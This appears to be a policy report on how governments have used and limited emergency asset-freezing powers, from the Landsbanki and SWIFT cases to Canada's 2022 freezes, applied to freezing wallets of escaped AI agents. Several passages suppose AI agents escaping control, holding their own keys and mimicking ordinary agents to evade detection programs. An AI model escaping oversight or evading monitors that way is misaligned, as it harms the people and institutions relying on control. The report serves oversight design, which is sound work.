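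In July 2025 the US Treasury also froze the assets of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge overseeing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of Trump. It accused Moraes of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free speech, and relied on the national emergency declared in 2017 over human rights abuse and corruption. In the Global Magnitsky Act, Congress had authorised sanctions for killings, torture and other gross violations against particular kinds of victim, such as people who expose official crimes, but the 2017 order covers anyone involved in "serious human rights abuse", which it does not define. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

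The text of section 1701(b) permitted most of this. Presidents usually declared a new emergency for a new kind of target, as the clause requires. But the president also describes the threat, and if the description is broad, the clause excludes little. When Clinton declared an emergency in March 1995, its title concerned the development of Iran's oil, but he described the threat as the "actions and policies" of Iran's government. Presidents expanded that emergency six times between 2010 and February 2026. They used it to punish human rights abuses, then to sanction Iran's textile industry, and then to threaten tariffs on Iran's trading partners, two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled out tariffs under IEEPA.

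Courts have seldom enforced the clause. Judges in New York in 2021 and Maine in 2025 stopped the government from punishing certain Americans for working with the International Criminal Court, but they ruled on free speech grounds.

The government has a good defence for sanctioning some of the newer targets. Nobody could have listed ransomware gangs when IEEPA became law in 1977, and Congress has often told presidents to use it against new kinds of wrongdoer. The defence is weaker for foreign judges, because even if the government may object to a prosecution, it is hard to see how freezing a judge's bank account deals with an emergency in the United States.

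### An Icelandic bank and a terrorism law

On 7 October 2008 Iceland's government took over Landsbanki, a failing bank that had sold online savings accounts to about 300,000 people in Britain. The next day the British Treasury froze nearly $4 billion of the bank's assets, according to JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008). HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) took effect at 10.10 a.m., ten minutes after ministers made it, and reached Parliament at noon. The freeze also covered funds that Iceland's government and regulators held in relation to the bank.

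The Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 against Landsbanki, and Icelanders were furious that an ally had apparently treated them as terrorists. For a time, the Treasury's website listed the bank alongside al-Qaeda.

But *First they came for the Icelanders*, a post on the British political blog Lib Dem Voice, pointed out that the part of the act on freezing orders never mentions terrorism. The Treasury may freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident has taken, or is likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy" or action that threatens the life or property of people in Britain.

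The economic trigger long predated the act. It came from a 1964 law that carried over wartime controls, and Britain had used that law to freeze Argentine assets at the start of the Falklands war in 1982. In 2001 the government moved the power into a long bill that it presented as a response to the September 11 attacks. Parliament passed the bill in about a month, and legislators debating terrorism had little reason to think about bank failures.

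The Treasury probably stayed within the wording of the law, though the facts were disputed. Alistair Darling, the finance minister, said on the morning of the freeze that Iceland's government had told him it did not intend to honour its obligations to British savers. Iceland denied this. A court might have decided whether Darling's belief was reasonable, but Iceland dropped its planned lawsuit over Landsbanki. Fastcase's *Britain Allowed To Freeze Billions In Assets To Combat Detriment To Economy*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says this strengthened the Treasury's claim to have acted lawfully. But Iceland still called the freeze "wrongful and unjustified", and it may have dropped the case for reasons other than a weak argument.

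The act's other limits worked better than its title. Both Houses of Parliament must approve each order within 28 days, the Treasury must keep it under review, and it expires after two years. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court contrasted these safeguards with an older law on United Nations sanctions, which let ministers freeze assets without parliamentary scrutiny. According to WordDisk's *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, both Houses approved that order on 28 October, 20 days after the freeze began. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009.

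The power also did not spread quickly to other targets. Its next notable use was against Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun, two Russians whom a public inquiry found responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London. HM Treasury froze their assets in 2016 and, when that order expired, replaced it with *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018* (2018), this time citing the threat to life.

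Parliament approved the Landsbanki order only after the bank's money had been frozen for nearly three weeks, though the Treasury could fairly say that it had protected savers with a power Parliament had granted. Anyone drafting a power over AI systems should therefore check what the trigger would allow if the law's title were ignored. If the trigger mentions harm to the economy, a minister may use it in a dispute that doesn't involve AI.

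### What happened to the SWIFT data

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages stored on a server in the United States. At the start of 2010 SWIFT changed its system so that many European messages stayed in Europe, and the Treasury needed the EU's consent to keep getting them. The European Parliament rejected one agreement that February and accepted a revised one in July.

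The agreement lets the Treasury use the data only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism or its financing. Several checks enforce that clause.

1. About once a month, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request that lists the countries and types of message it wants. It may not ask for data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers.
2. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy with the Treasury's reasons. SWIFT hands over the data only if Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible.
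3. Before searching the data, a Treasury analyst must record how the search relates to terrorism.
4. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission review every search. They can watch it as it happens, ask for more information and block it, and the Treasury shares no results until they have finished.
5. The Treasury must delete any message that no analyst has extracted within five years of receiving it.

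Europol approved the first four requests it checked, partly because of what American officials had told its staff in person. Its data protection inspectors visited in November 2010 and found the requests too abstract for anyone to judge whether they were narrow enough, according to *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011), an article by the European digital rights group EDRi. The inspectors concluded that relying on these conversations made a proper audit "impossible", as EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* (2011) reports. Alexander Alvaro, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the agreement, said members felt betrayed.

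Europol (2011) replied that the agreement was always meant to cover bulk data, so a request could not name suspects. The link to terrorism had to be shown later, when an analyst searched the data. By April 2011 Europol had approved all eight requests it had received, but it had asked for more written information about five of them and had once taken 16 days over a check that should take two. It accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations.

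The delays suggest that Europol's staff did read the requests, but they were poorly placed to refuse one. Europol never sees the data and cannot tell how much the Treasury receives, and its own investigators benefit from the results.

The Treasury documented its requests better over time. Its supporting documents grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, according to the European Commission (2012), though Europol rejected none of the 21 requests it checked in the period under review. But better documents could not make the transfers small. Statewatch's *EU-USA COOPERATION* quotes the inspectors, who in 2015 still saw a "clear tension" between narrow requests and a programme built on massive, regular transfers. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2019) examined six later requests and concluded that Europol managed the checks well overall.

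The overseers' work provides clearer evidence. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers the three years to November 2021, says the overseers checked all 29,807 searches that analysts made. They queried 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260 searches, because the search terms were too broad. They examined most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day. The Commission's team checked 20 searches itself and found no breach.

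A low rate of blocked searches could mean that analysts behave because they know somebody reads every search, or that the overseers are lenient. Outsiders cannot tell which, because much of the evidence is secret and the review team comes from the governments that made the agreement. Still, the report describes no search unrelated to terrorism, and the overseers stopped more than a hundred that went too far.

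The programme's overseers can only monitor searches made within it. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency was reading SWIFT traffic by other means. The US Treasury assured the European Commission that no American agency had collected the data from SWIFT outside the agreement. The Commission accepted this assurance, although the overseers had no way to check it.

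Deletion has mostly worked too. The Treasury met the first deadline in July 2012, and since January 2018 its system has deleted old messages automatically. In September 2020 the Treasury found that staff had accidentally kept a copy of some expired data while moving files to new storage. It told the independent auditors, who watched it delete the copy a week later. Analysts had never been able to search it.

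The five-year limit does not cover messages that an analyst has opened, even for a few seconds. The Treasury may keep those for as long as an investigation needs them, and the Commission's team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes those that prove useless. During the three years under review, the Treasury identified no extracted data that it needed to delete. It was working on software that would return unused messages to the pool covered by the five-year limit.

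Individual complaints have added almost nothing to these checks, since people are unlikely to complain about a search they don't know about. Europeans can ask through their national data protection authority whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but nobody did so in those three years, and nobody had ever brought a claim for redress in the United States.

European governments defend the programme as useful and use it heavily. Member states and Europol made 508 requests for searches in the three years under review, compared with 15 in the agreement's first six months. The programme produced more than 58,000 leads for them between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. A lead may be a single payment, so the figure is a poor measure of how many attacks were prevented.

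The stated purpose has stayed the same, but the understanding of terrorism has shifted. After an evaluation covering 2019 and 2020, the Treasury recommended adding three countries or territories to its requests because of the threat from racially or ethnically motivated extremists. It also recommended dropping three others and two types of message that had produced little. These changes look like ordinary adjustments to a new danger, and Europol could question them.

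A larger expansion may come from the EU itself. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a study for a new European system that would retrieve financial data to track both terrorist funding and the proceeds of organised crime. The system, planned to be running by 2030, would cover cryptocurrency transfers as well as payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, which the American agreement leaves out. The terrorism-only clause has apparently held for 16 years, but officials still want a similar tool for other crimes.

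### From terrorism to strip clubs

Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, helps investigators find bank accounts they don't know about. The US Treasury's FinCEN bureau sends a list of names to more than 14,000 banks and other firms, usually every two weeks. Each firm has 14 days to check whether it has held an account for anyone on the list in the past year or handled a transaction for them in the past six months. It reports only that it has found a match. Investigators then need a subpoena or something similar to get the records.

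Such a search would be very useful to an official looking for a runaway agent's second bank account. The section limits it to people reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. Money laundering is a far wider ground than terrorism, because it covers handling the proceeds of any of a long list of crimes, including bribery and many kinds of fraud.

In 2003 the FBI used section 314 of the Patriot Act to look into the finances of Michael Galardi, a Las Vegas strip-club owner suspected of bribing local politicians. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had voted for the act, complained that Congress had intended it for terrorism. But the text also named money laundering, and FinCEN's figures show that most requests since then have concerned it.

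FinCEN has also widened the section without going back to Congress. In 2010 it changed its rules so that state and local police, and some European investigators, could request searches. Another part of the section lets banks share suspicions with each other and protects them from lawsuits when they do. In December 2020 FinCEN told banks they could use this protection even if they could not identify the crime behind the suspicious money.

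No judge or outside overseer approves the searches. The investigating agency certifies that it has credible evidence, and FinCEN reviews the request. The strongest early resistance came from the banks, whose complaints about the workload led FinCEN to suspend the searches for several months starting in late 2002.

The government can fairly argue that the wider use was lawful from the start and that corrupt officials hide money much as terrorists do. Congress had also been open about money laundering, which appears in the title of that part of the act. But the public debate was mainly about terrorism, and voters who followed it would have had little idea that they were getting a general tool for financial investigations.

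### Four kinds of mission creep

Powers spread in different ways, and a safeguard that works against one kind of mission creep may do nothing about another.

Broad drafting explains the Landsbanki freeze and the Las Vegas case. In both, the law already allowed the use that surprised people, so a judge would have had no breach to correct. IEEPA has the same weakness to a greater degree, because each president can declare a new threat. Only drafters can prevent this kind of spread, by listing the permitted uses and leaving out general phrases about the economy or national security.

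Amendment is a more open way to widen a power. The 1917 act behind IEEPA originally exempted transfers of credit for transactions wholly within the United States, and Congress dropped the exemption when it widened the act in 1933. A legislature is entitled to change its mind, so not every amendment is an abuse. The useful safeguard is to let only the legislature add to the list of permitted uses. If a freeze law lets the finance ministry add new uses by regulation, as FinCEN added new users to section 314, the list will soon grow.

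Officials can reinterpret a law without changing its wording. FinCEN's advice of December 2020 is a mild and public example. The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, when it treated the use of an Anthropic model as an export. Judges who interpret the law for themselves are the best protection, but nobody can challenge a new reading without knowing about it. A law could require officials to publish the legal basis for every order on the day they make it.

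The spread of financial powers is hardest to see when it happens through the reuse of data. Suppose investigators trace payments from an escaped AI agent to a small hosting firm, and the records show that the firm's owner has been evading tax. If they pass the records to the tax authority, they have used the power for a new purpose without a new order. The owner may never learn where the evidence came from. Closed lists of targets do not prevent this, because the original search was legitimate.

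### Which controls have evidence behind them

Closed lists have worked best where it was easy to tell what they excluded. Europol and its inspectors argued for months about whether requests met the SWIFT agreement's vague requirement to be "as narrow as possible", but the agreement's precise ban on data from the Single Euro Payments Area has caused no such trouble. The Treasury, Europol and SWIFT all told the Commission that nobody had requested or sent any of this data. SWIFT can recognise it without relying on the Treasury's judgement. A freeze law could let banks make a similar check if each order had to state which AI system had escaped and how the wallet was connected to it.

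There is fairly good evidence for having an outsider check each use of a financial power. The SWIFT overseers blocked searches that the Treasury's own analysts had considered proper, usually without delaying the work. Europol reviewed whole requests, which improved the paperwork but led to no known refusals. The SWIFT overseers had more information because they could see each search and the reason for it. They also handled about 830 searches a month, probably many more than the wallets a government would freeze in an AI emergency. An independent reviewer on call could read an order in the minutes before it took effect and stop it if it had nothing to do with an escaped system.

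Deletion duties work when they have a fixed date and someone outside the agency can confirm that the data was deleted. The Treasury's lapse in 2020 was small and lasted about six months past the scheduled deletion date. The open-ended rule for extracted messages has led to much less deletion. In an AI freeze, the risky data would be the records of innocent people who had dealt with the agent, and "as long as necessary" would be a poor limit on how long to keep them.

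None of the four laws offers a real test of barring prosecutors from using evidence that investigators found while pursuing another purpose. In the United States, a legislature would have to write that rule expressly, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records, and American courts seldom reject evidence merely because officials broke a statute.

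Germany has tried a strict purpose limit on the records from its motorway tolls for lorries. The law originally reserved the records for collecting tolls but did not expressly rule out their use under other laws, and in 2003 a local court allowed investigators to obtain them. Parliament responded in 2004 by banning anyone from using or seizing the records under any other law, and a court in Magdeburg enforced the ban in 2006.

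Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Toll records might have shown which lorries had passed each place at the right time, but the ban prevented detectives from searching them. They set up their own number-plate cameras, which eventually led them to the driver. A legislature that wants to keep AI emergency records away from other investigations should expect a case like this and decide beforehand whether to allow an exception when lives are at risk.

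## What happens when funds are frozen on suspicion

A purpose limitation does little for people whose accounts the government freezes by mistake. In the first hour after an AI agent escapes, officials will rarely know who controls a wallet. A law that lets them act in time must therefore let them act on suspicion, and they will sometimes be wrong. Canada, Britain and the United States have all frozen money on suspicion, with very different rules about what officials had to do next.

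### Canada's nine days

At the end of January 2022 hundreds of trucks and other vehicles blocked the centre of Ottawa in a protest against Covid-19 rules. Other protesters blocked crossings on the American border. On 14 February the federal government declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act. Parliament had passed the act in 1988 to replace a much broader wartime law, and the 1988 act contains most of the limits that supporters of a narrow power recommend.

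1. The cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to Canada's security, as the law on its intelligence service defines one. The threat must also amount to a national emergency, which no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.
2. The government must give both Houses of Parliament its reasons within seven sitting days. Each House then votes, and the emergency ends if either refuses to confirm it.
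3. The emergency lapses after 30 days unless the government continues it, which requires further votes.
4. The government must hold an inquiry after every use of the act, as Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations* explains. The inquiry has 360 days from the end of the emergency to report, according to meadowlakeNOW.

The order on bank accounts followed on 15 February. The Federal Court of Appeal described how it worked in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding sites had to stop dealing with any "designated person", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly took part in a banned protest or supplied one. No judge approved the freezes, and the order named nobody. Each firm had to work out "on a continuing basis" which customers were designated,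 and report their property and transactions to the police or the intelligence service. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) also contained an immunity clause for firms that complied.

The firms had little idea how to identify these customers. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave them some names, taken from criminal investigations and from vehicles in central Ottawa. Beyond that, it told them to "leverage the news" and use what they could find on the internet and social media.

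Official counts of the frozen accounts differ slightly. The appeal judges put the number at about 257, after the RCMP had shared information on about 57 people and organisations. Richard Bilodeau, a finance department official, told a parliamentary committee that there were about 260 accounts holding C$7.8 million, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A government answer to Parliament, on the same site, counted about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, and C$7.9 million. A payment processor accounted for C$3.8 million of that, so the other products averaged less than C$15,000 each.

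Most firms seem to have been cautious. Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association told the committee that the six largest banks, which have more than 60 million customers, froze 180 accounts (evidence on openparliament.ca). Michael Hatch, who spoke for the credit unions, said "you could count on one hand" the accounts they froze without a name from the police. He wanted the government to supply explicit lists in future, so that firms would not have to judge their customers' conduct.

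The order lasted from 15 to 23 February. A finance official testified that firms began unfreezing accounts on 21 February, after the RCMP sent them new information, and finished by 24 February (Parliament of Canada, 2022). The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February, by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it while the Senate was still debating it, so neither a parliamentary vote nor the 30-day limit ended any of the freezes.

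### Mistakes nobody counted

No official figure exists for how many of these freezes were wrong. The Western Standard, a conservative Alberta newspaper, cited a report that finance officials admitted never verifying whether all the freezes were justified. The department had relied on banks to act in good faith.

Some innocent people lost access to money. The inquiry heard evidence of effects on people with no connection to the protests, according to *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023). The order made no exception for joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could be unable to pay for groceries. The government later argued in court that protesters could otherwise have evaded the freeze through the joint holder. The order also allowed no withdrawals for living costs. Hatch described a mortgage being frozen.

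People did not always know that a freeze was coming. Superintendent Denis Beaudoin, who oversaw the measures for the RCMP, told the committee that officers had first contacted a number of people to ask where they were, and that many said they were in the blockades and not leaving. But he said in his affidavit that nobody had contacted the suspects whom the Ottawa and Ontario police had identified. The order gave people no procedure for disputing a freeze.

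Paul Rouleau, the Ontario appeal judge who led the inquiry, thought the order should have included a way to take people off the list. The government wanted the freeze to persuade protesters to go home, but it had no rule for releasing the money of those who did. Banks were unsure how to tell when a customer named by the police was no longer designated. Freezing an AI agent's wallet would make this problem worse, because no bank could see whether the agent had stopped the activity that led to the freeze. Someone would have to be responsible for deciding when a wallet was safe to release.

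Cryptocurrency was harder to freeze. That week, Ottawa residents who were suing the protesters won a separate court order, without using the emergency powers, that covered the organisers' bitcoin. One company, Nunchuk, replied that it could not freeze its users' money because they held their own keys. A software provider would likewise be unable to freeze the money of an AI agent that held its own keys.

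### One threshold, two answers

In February 2023 Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the threshold for declaring an emergency. He found the decision difficult and wrote that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" (Sarnia News Today, 2023). He accepted that reasonable and informed people could disagree.

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal powers. Three appeal judges upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to national security or a national emergency within the meaning of the act. It had also not shown that existing laws were unable to resolve the situation.

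Two pieces of evidence hurt the government's case. The director of the intelligence service told the inquiry that his agency never assessed the protests as a threat to security under its own statute, whose definition the Emergencies Act uses. He had nevertheless advised the prime minister to use the act. Just before the declaration, the head of the RCMP wrote to the public safety minister's chief of staff that the police had not yet exhausted the tools available to them. She never got to present that view to the ministers and officials advising the prime minister.

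The government argues that the judges used "20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, because ministers could not know that the remaining blockades would end peacefully. But the RCMP commissioner wrote her email before the declaration, and the intelligence service made its assessment at the time. The appeal judges also suggested that the government could have limited its ban on protests to Ontario and Alberta, then extended it if necessary, which the act expressly allows.

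On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and two cross-appeals by civil liberties groups. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows written arguments due as late as May 2027 and no hearing date. The final ruling will therefore come more than five years after the nine-day freeze.

Canada's experience weakens the case for relying on a carefully defined trigger. The act has one, and judges enforced it, but only long after everyone had their money back. A business that missed its payroll in February 2022 would have gained nothing from winning in court in 2026, except perhaps a claim for compensation under the act. To help a person during the freeze, a review has to happen within days and cover that person's account as well as the declaration.

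### Freezing and searching

Mosley had also held that the freezes breached the right to be free from unreasonable search and seizure under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The appeal judges disagreed, reasoning that this right protects privacy and that stopping someone from using an account reveals nothing about them.

They did find a breach in the rules on sharing information. Whenever a firm had "reason to believe" that a customer was designated, it had to send the police private financial records without a warrant. Those records might contain evidence of a crime that carried up to five years in prison, and the order didn't limit what the police could do with them. The Federal Court of Appeal called the suggestion that banks might rely on news reports and social media to identify designated customers "troubling in the extreme".

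The judges then listed less intrusive ways to share the information. The government could have barred the police from using the records to prosecute people under the emergency rules, or required a court's permission first. It could also have required stronger evidence, approval before each disclosure, and a way to challenge mistakes. This supports including a ban on reusing evidence in a freeze law, because the judges treated such a ban as practical even in a crisis.

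### Britain's two stages

Parliament passed the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010 after the UK Supreme Court struck down earlier Treasury orders against terrorist suspects. The act, which is no longer in force, addressed the weakness of early evidence by splitting a freeze into two stages.

1. The Treasury could impose an interim freeze if it reasonably suspected that a person was or had been involved in terrorism, and considered the freeze necessary to protect the public. An interim freeze lasted at most 30 days. The Treasury could not impose another on the same person using the same or substantially the same evidence.
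2. To keep the money frozen, the Treasury needed reasonable belief, a higher standard than suspicion. This final freeze lasted a year, and the Treasury could renew it only if the conditions still applied.

A target could appeal to the High Court, and the Treasury could license payments for food, rent or legal fees. The Treasury reported to Parliament every quarter, and an independent reviewer examined how the law worked.

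The British act's bar on a repeat interim freeze resembles the rule in *Sloan*, where the US Supreme Court stopped the SEC from repeatedly suspending trading over the same facts. But the British rule was written into the statute, so nobody had to litigate for years to establish it. The higher standard for a final freeze also gave investigators a reason to keep working, because a suspicion that was no stronger after 30 days would not support one.

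When the barrister David Anderson reviewed the act in its early years, the system covered a few dozen people and groups, and the total frozen was well under £1 million. The Treasury had to respond publicly to his recommendations, as it did after his third report (HM Treasury, 2014). The system was too small to show how well the two stages would work in an AI emergency, when the Treasury might have to reconsider hundreds of wallets in the same month. But it does show that a government could work for a decade with a short interim stage and a higher standard afterwards.

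### What Britain kept and dropped

Britain dropped the two-stage model when it left the European Union and needed its own sanctions law. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 covers, among other things, terrorism, human rights abuse and foreign policy. It kept licences for basic expenses, court review, and an independent reviewer for terrorism-related freezes.

The UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 removed the earlier requirement that a minister move from suspicion to belief to keep a freeze in place. A minister now needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in the activity the sanctions target, and the freeze has no automatic end date. The act also replaced the full appeal with a narrower review, in which judges apply the principles they use for other government decisions. The person must first ask the minister to reconsider, and can win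 damages only by showing bad faith. The UK Supreme Court upheld Eugene Shvidler's freeze under this act in 2025.

The 2018 act at first required ministers to review each freeze every three years. Parliament removed that duty in the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022, which it passed in two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The same act added an urgent procedure. A minister can freeze a person's assets without meeting the usual test if the United States, the European Union, Australia or Canada has imposed similar sanctions on that person and acting urgently is in the public interest. The freeze lapses after 56 days unless the minister extends it for another 56 days or certifies that the usual test is met. By the end of an extension, the minister must meet the usual test or lift the freeze.

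Britain announced sanctions on more than 350 people and organisations on the day the 2022 act became law. The procedure saved time, and its deadline is a safeguard. But the higher standard a minister must eventually meet is only reasonable suspicion, which under the 2010 act was enough to freeze funds for just 30 days.

Copying another country's list would spread its mistakes. If an American agency froze the wrong wallet and Britain followed, the owner would face two freezes based on one piece of evidence. Governments would still be tempted to copy lists in an AI emergency, since an escaped agent could hold money in several countries at once.

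British courts can freeze an account on suspicion for up to two years if it holds at least £1,000. Police and other agencies apply for the order, often without telling the owner (2 Hare Court, 2026). Anyone affected can ask the court to change or end it. A judge sees the evidence before the freeze begins, which may justify letting it last longer than one that a minister imposes alone.

### American freezes with no deadline

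IEEPA's clause on blocking property "during the pendency of an investigation" sets no standard of proof and no deadline for the investigation. OFAC can therefore keep money frozen for years without ever deciding that the owner belongs on a sanctions list.

In February 2006 OFAC used this power to freeze the funds of KindHearts, a Muslim charity in Toledo, Ohio, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. The charity could no longer operate. In August 2009, with the investigation still unfinished, Judge James Carr ruled that the government had violated the charity's constitutional rights. He held that the freeze was a seizure, so the Fourth Amendment required the government to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability based on evidence. The government had also failed to tell KindHearts clearly what it was accused of or give it a meaningful chance to respond.

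In 2010 Carr allowed the government to try to show probable cause after the fact, rather than releasing the money outright. The two sides settled more than five years after the freeze, and KindHearts closed.

One trial judge's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, although a federal appeals court in the western states reached a similar conclusion in 2011 about a charity in Oregon. Carr's answer also differs from the Canadian one because the American right protects possession of property as well as privacy, so a freeze can violate it even if nobody reads the account records. A law that gave the owner prompt notice, a summary of the reasons and a hearing on probable cause would satisfy much of what Carr required, while still letting the government act freely in the first hours.

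The rules compare as follows.

| Power | Evidence needed at the start | Who decides | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2022 order | Taking part in or supplying a banned protest | Banks, often using police names | Until the person stopped or the emergency ended |
| UK interim freeze, 2010 act | Reasonable suspicion | The Treasury | 30 days |
| UK final freeze, 2010 act | Reasonable belief | The Treasury | One year, renewable |
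| UK sanctions, 2018 act | Reasonable grounds to suspect | A minister | No fixed end |
| UK urgent procedure, 2022 act | Similar sanctions by a listed ally | A minister | 56 days, with one extension of 56 |
| UK account freezing order | Reasonable suspicion | A court | Two years |
| US blocking during an investigation | None stated in IEEPA | OFAC | No fixed end |

### Holding digital assets

An AI agent is likely to keep at least some of its money in stablecoins. Under the GENIUS Act, licensed American stablecoin issuers will have to obey lawful freezing orders. Such an order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. An order to freeze "all wallets under the control of escaped AI systems" would surely be too vague, because the issuer could not tell which wallets to freeze.

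The act sets no general time limit for such a freeze. The limit depends on the law under which the order was issued, so a freeze under IEEPA could last as long as the investigation. The act improves the means of freezing tokens but sets no deadline for the government to justify a freeze to the owner.

The CLARITY Act, a bill on the wider digital-asset market, could add a temporary hold. The House passed its version in July 2025. A draft the Senate Banking Committee published in January 2026 would allow the Treasury and certain other agencies to have stablecoin issuers and other digital-asset firms hold a transaction for up to 30 days without a court order, with extensions possible. This would give officials roughly as much time as Britain's interim freeze did, but whether it was as fair would depend on the extensions. If an agency could extend the hold by repeating its original suspicion,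 the hold would work more like FinCEN's renewable reporting orders than like the British model.

Britain uses the courts instead. Since April 2024 they have been able to freeze cryptocurrency wallets under rules broadly similar to those for bank accounts, as Gherson's *How the SFO and HMRC use Crypto Wallet Freezing Orders* (2026) explains. These orders apply to wallets administered by a firm with a British connection, so the court has no such firm to instruct when an agent holds its own keys.

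### Ten thousand innocent accounts

Canada's police identified whose accounts to freeze by starting with trucks they could see. An official scanning every account for escaped AI agents would have much less evidence to start from. Because few accounts would be used by such agents, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people.

Suppose people and companies have 10 million accounts run by AI agents, and 10 of those agents are out of control. A program scans all the accounts, catches 99 per cent of the out-of-control agents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, and a real program would probably make more errors.

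The program flags 9.9 of the 10 escaped agents on average. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,990 innocent accounts, which is almost exactly 10,000. Only about one flag in 1,000 is right, because there are so many innocent accounts that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

Freezing every flagged account for 30 days would therefore block about 10,000 innocent owners from their money to stop ten agents. Quick human review would not easily solve this. The overseers of the SWIFT programme checked about 830 searches a month, and at that rate the flags would take a year to review. The Canadian appeal judges quoted an earlier ruling that a search method which "captures an inordinate number of innocent individuals cannot be reasonable". They were discussing access to bank records, but the principle applies equally to freezes.

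A second check could help a great deal. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the escaped agents that reach it and wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent of the innocent accounts. If its mistakes are independent of the first program's, it confirms about 8.9 escaped agents and 10 innocent accounts. Nearly half the freezes would then be correct, but about one escaped agent in ten would be missed.

That result depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Both would probably look for similar signs, such as a sudden burst of spending on servers with no human logging in. Both would flag a small company that rents hundreds of servers overnight for a legitimate project. Two programs might also have been trained on the same few examples of escaped agents, and a tired human reviewer may trust a flag because a computer raised it. The table shows what happens if the second check is worse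 at clearing accounts that the first wrongly flagged.

| Checks used | Escaped agents flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check confirms 0.1% of the innocent accounts | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Second check confirms 1% of them | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| Second check confirms 10% of them | 8.9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

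An escaped agent could make matters worse by copying ordinary agents' habits. If it avoided bursts of spending, it might evade both checks for the same reason, which would also lower the share of agents caught.

Better initial evidence increases the share of correct flags more than a better detector does. Suppose the company that lost the agent can trace its payments to a group of 1,000 accounts that includes all ten escaped agents. The first program alone would flag, on average, 9.9 escaped agents and about one innocent account. Roughly nine flags in ten would be right because the program, though no more accurate than before, would be checking only 990 innocent accounts.

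A freeze law could bar officials from freezing a wallet on a detector's flag alone. They would also need a specific link between the wallet and a known escape, such as a payment from the missing agent or a key found on one of its servers. An agent with no traceable link to a known escape would remain free for longer, but the government would not freeze thousands of accounts because their owners' software had behaved oddly overnight.

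## Can AI loss of control be defined precisely enough to bind a government?

A rule that ties each frozen wallet to a known escape works only if officials, banks and judges agree on what counts as an escape. Legislators and researchers have written several definitions of AI loss of control since 2025. The definitions differ on whether anyone must be hurt, and even on whether the AI must be disobeying somebody.

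### Six definitions

Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act makes a "loss-of-control scenario" one of the grounds for a shutdown order. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 uses the same phrase mainly to set out what a Department of Energy testing programme should look for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. In Britain, MPs and peers have proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers in an AI emergency.

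Two more definitions come from outside legislatures. One is in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by a large panel of experts, backed by about thirty governments. The other is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and published a set of grades of loss of control in November 2025.

| Source | What counts | Serious harm needed? | Legal effect |
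|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | The government may order a shutdown |
| Hawley's bill | A system disobeys instructions, breaks rules, exceeds its intended scope or does one of several similar things | No | Guides federal testing |
| SB 53 | Loss of control, which the law does not define | Yes, death or bodily injury | The developer must report it |
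| UK amendments | AI contributes to a security or operational failure in an important network | A catastrophic risk is enough | A minister may order a shutdown |
| International AI Safety Report | A system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | None |
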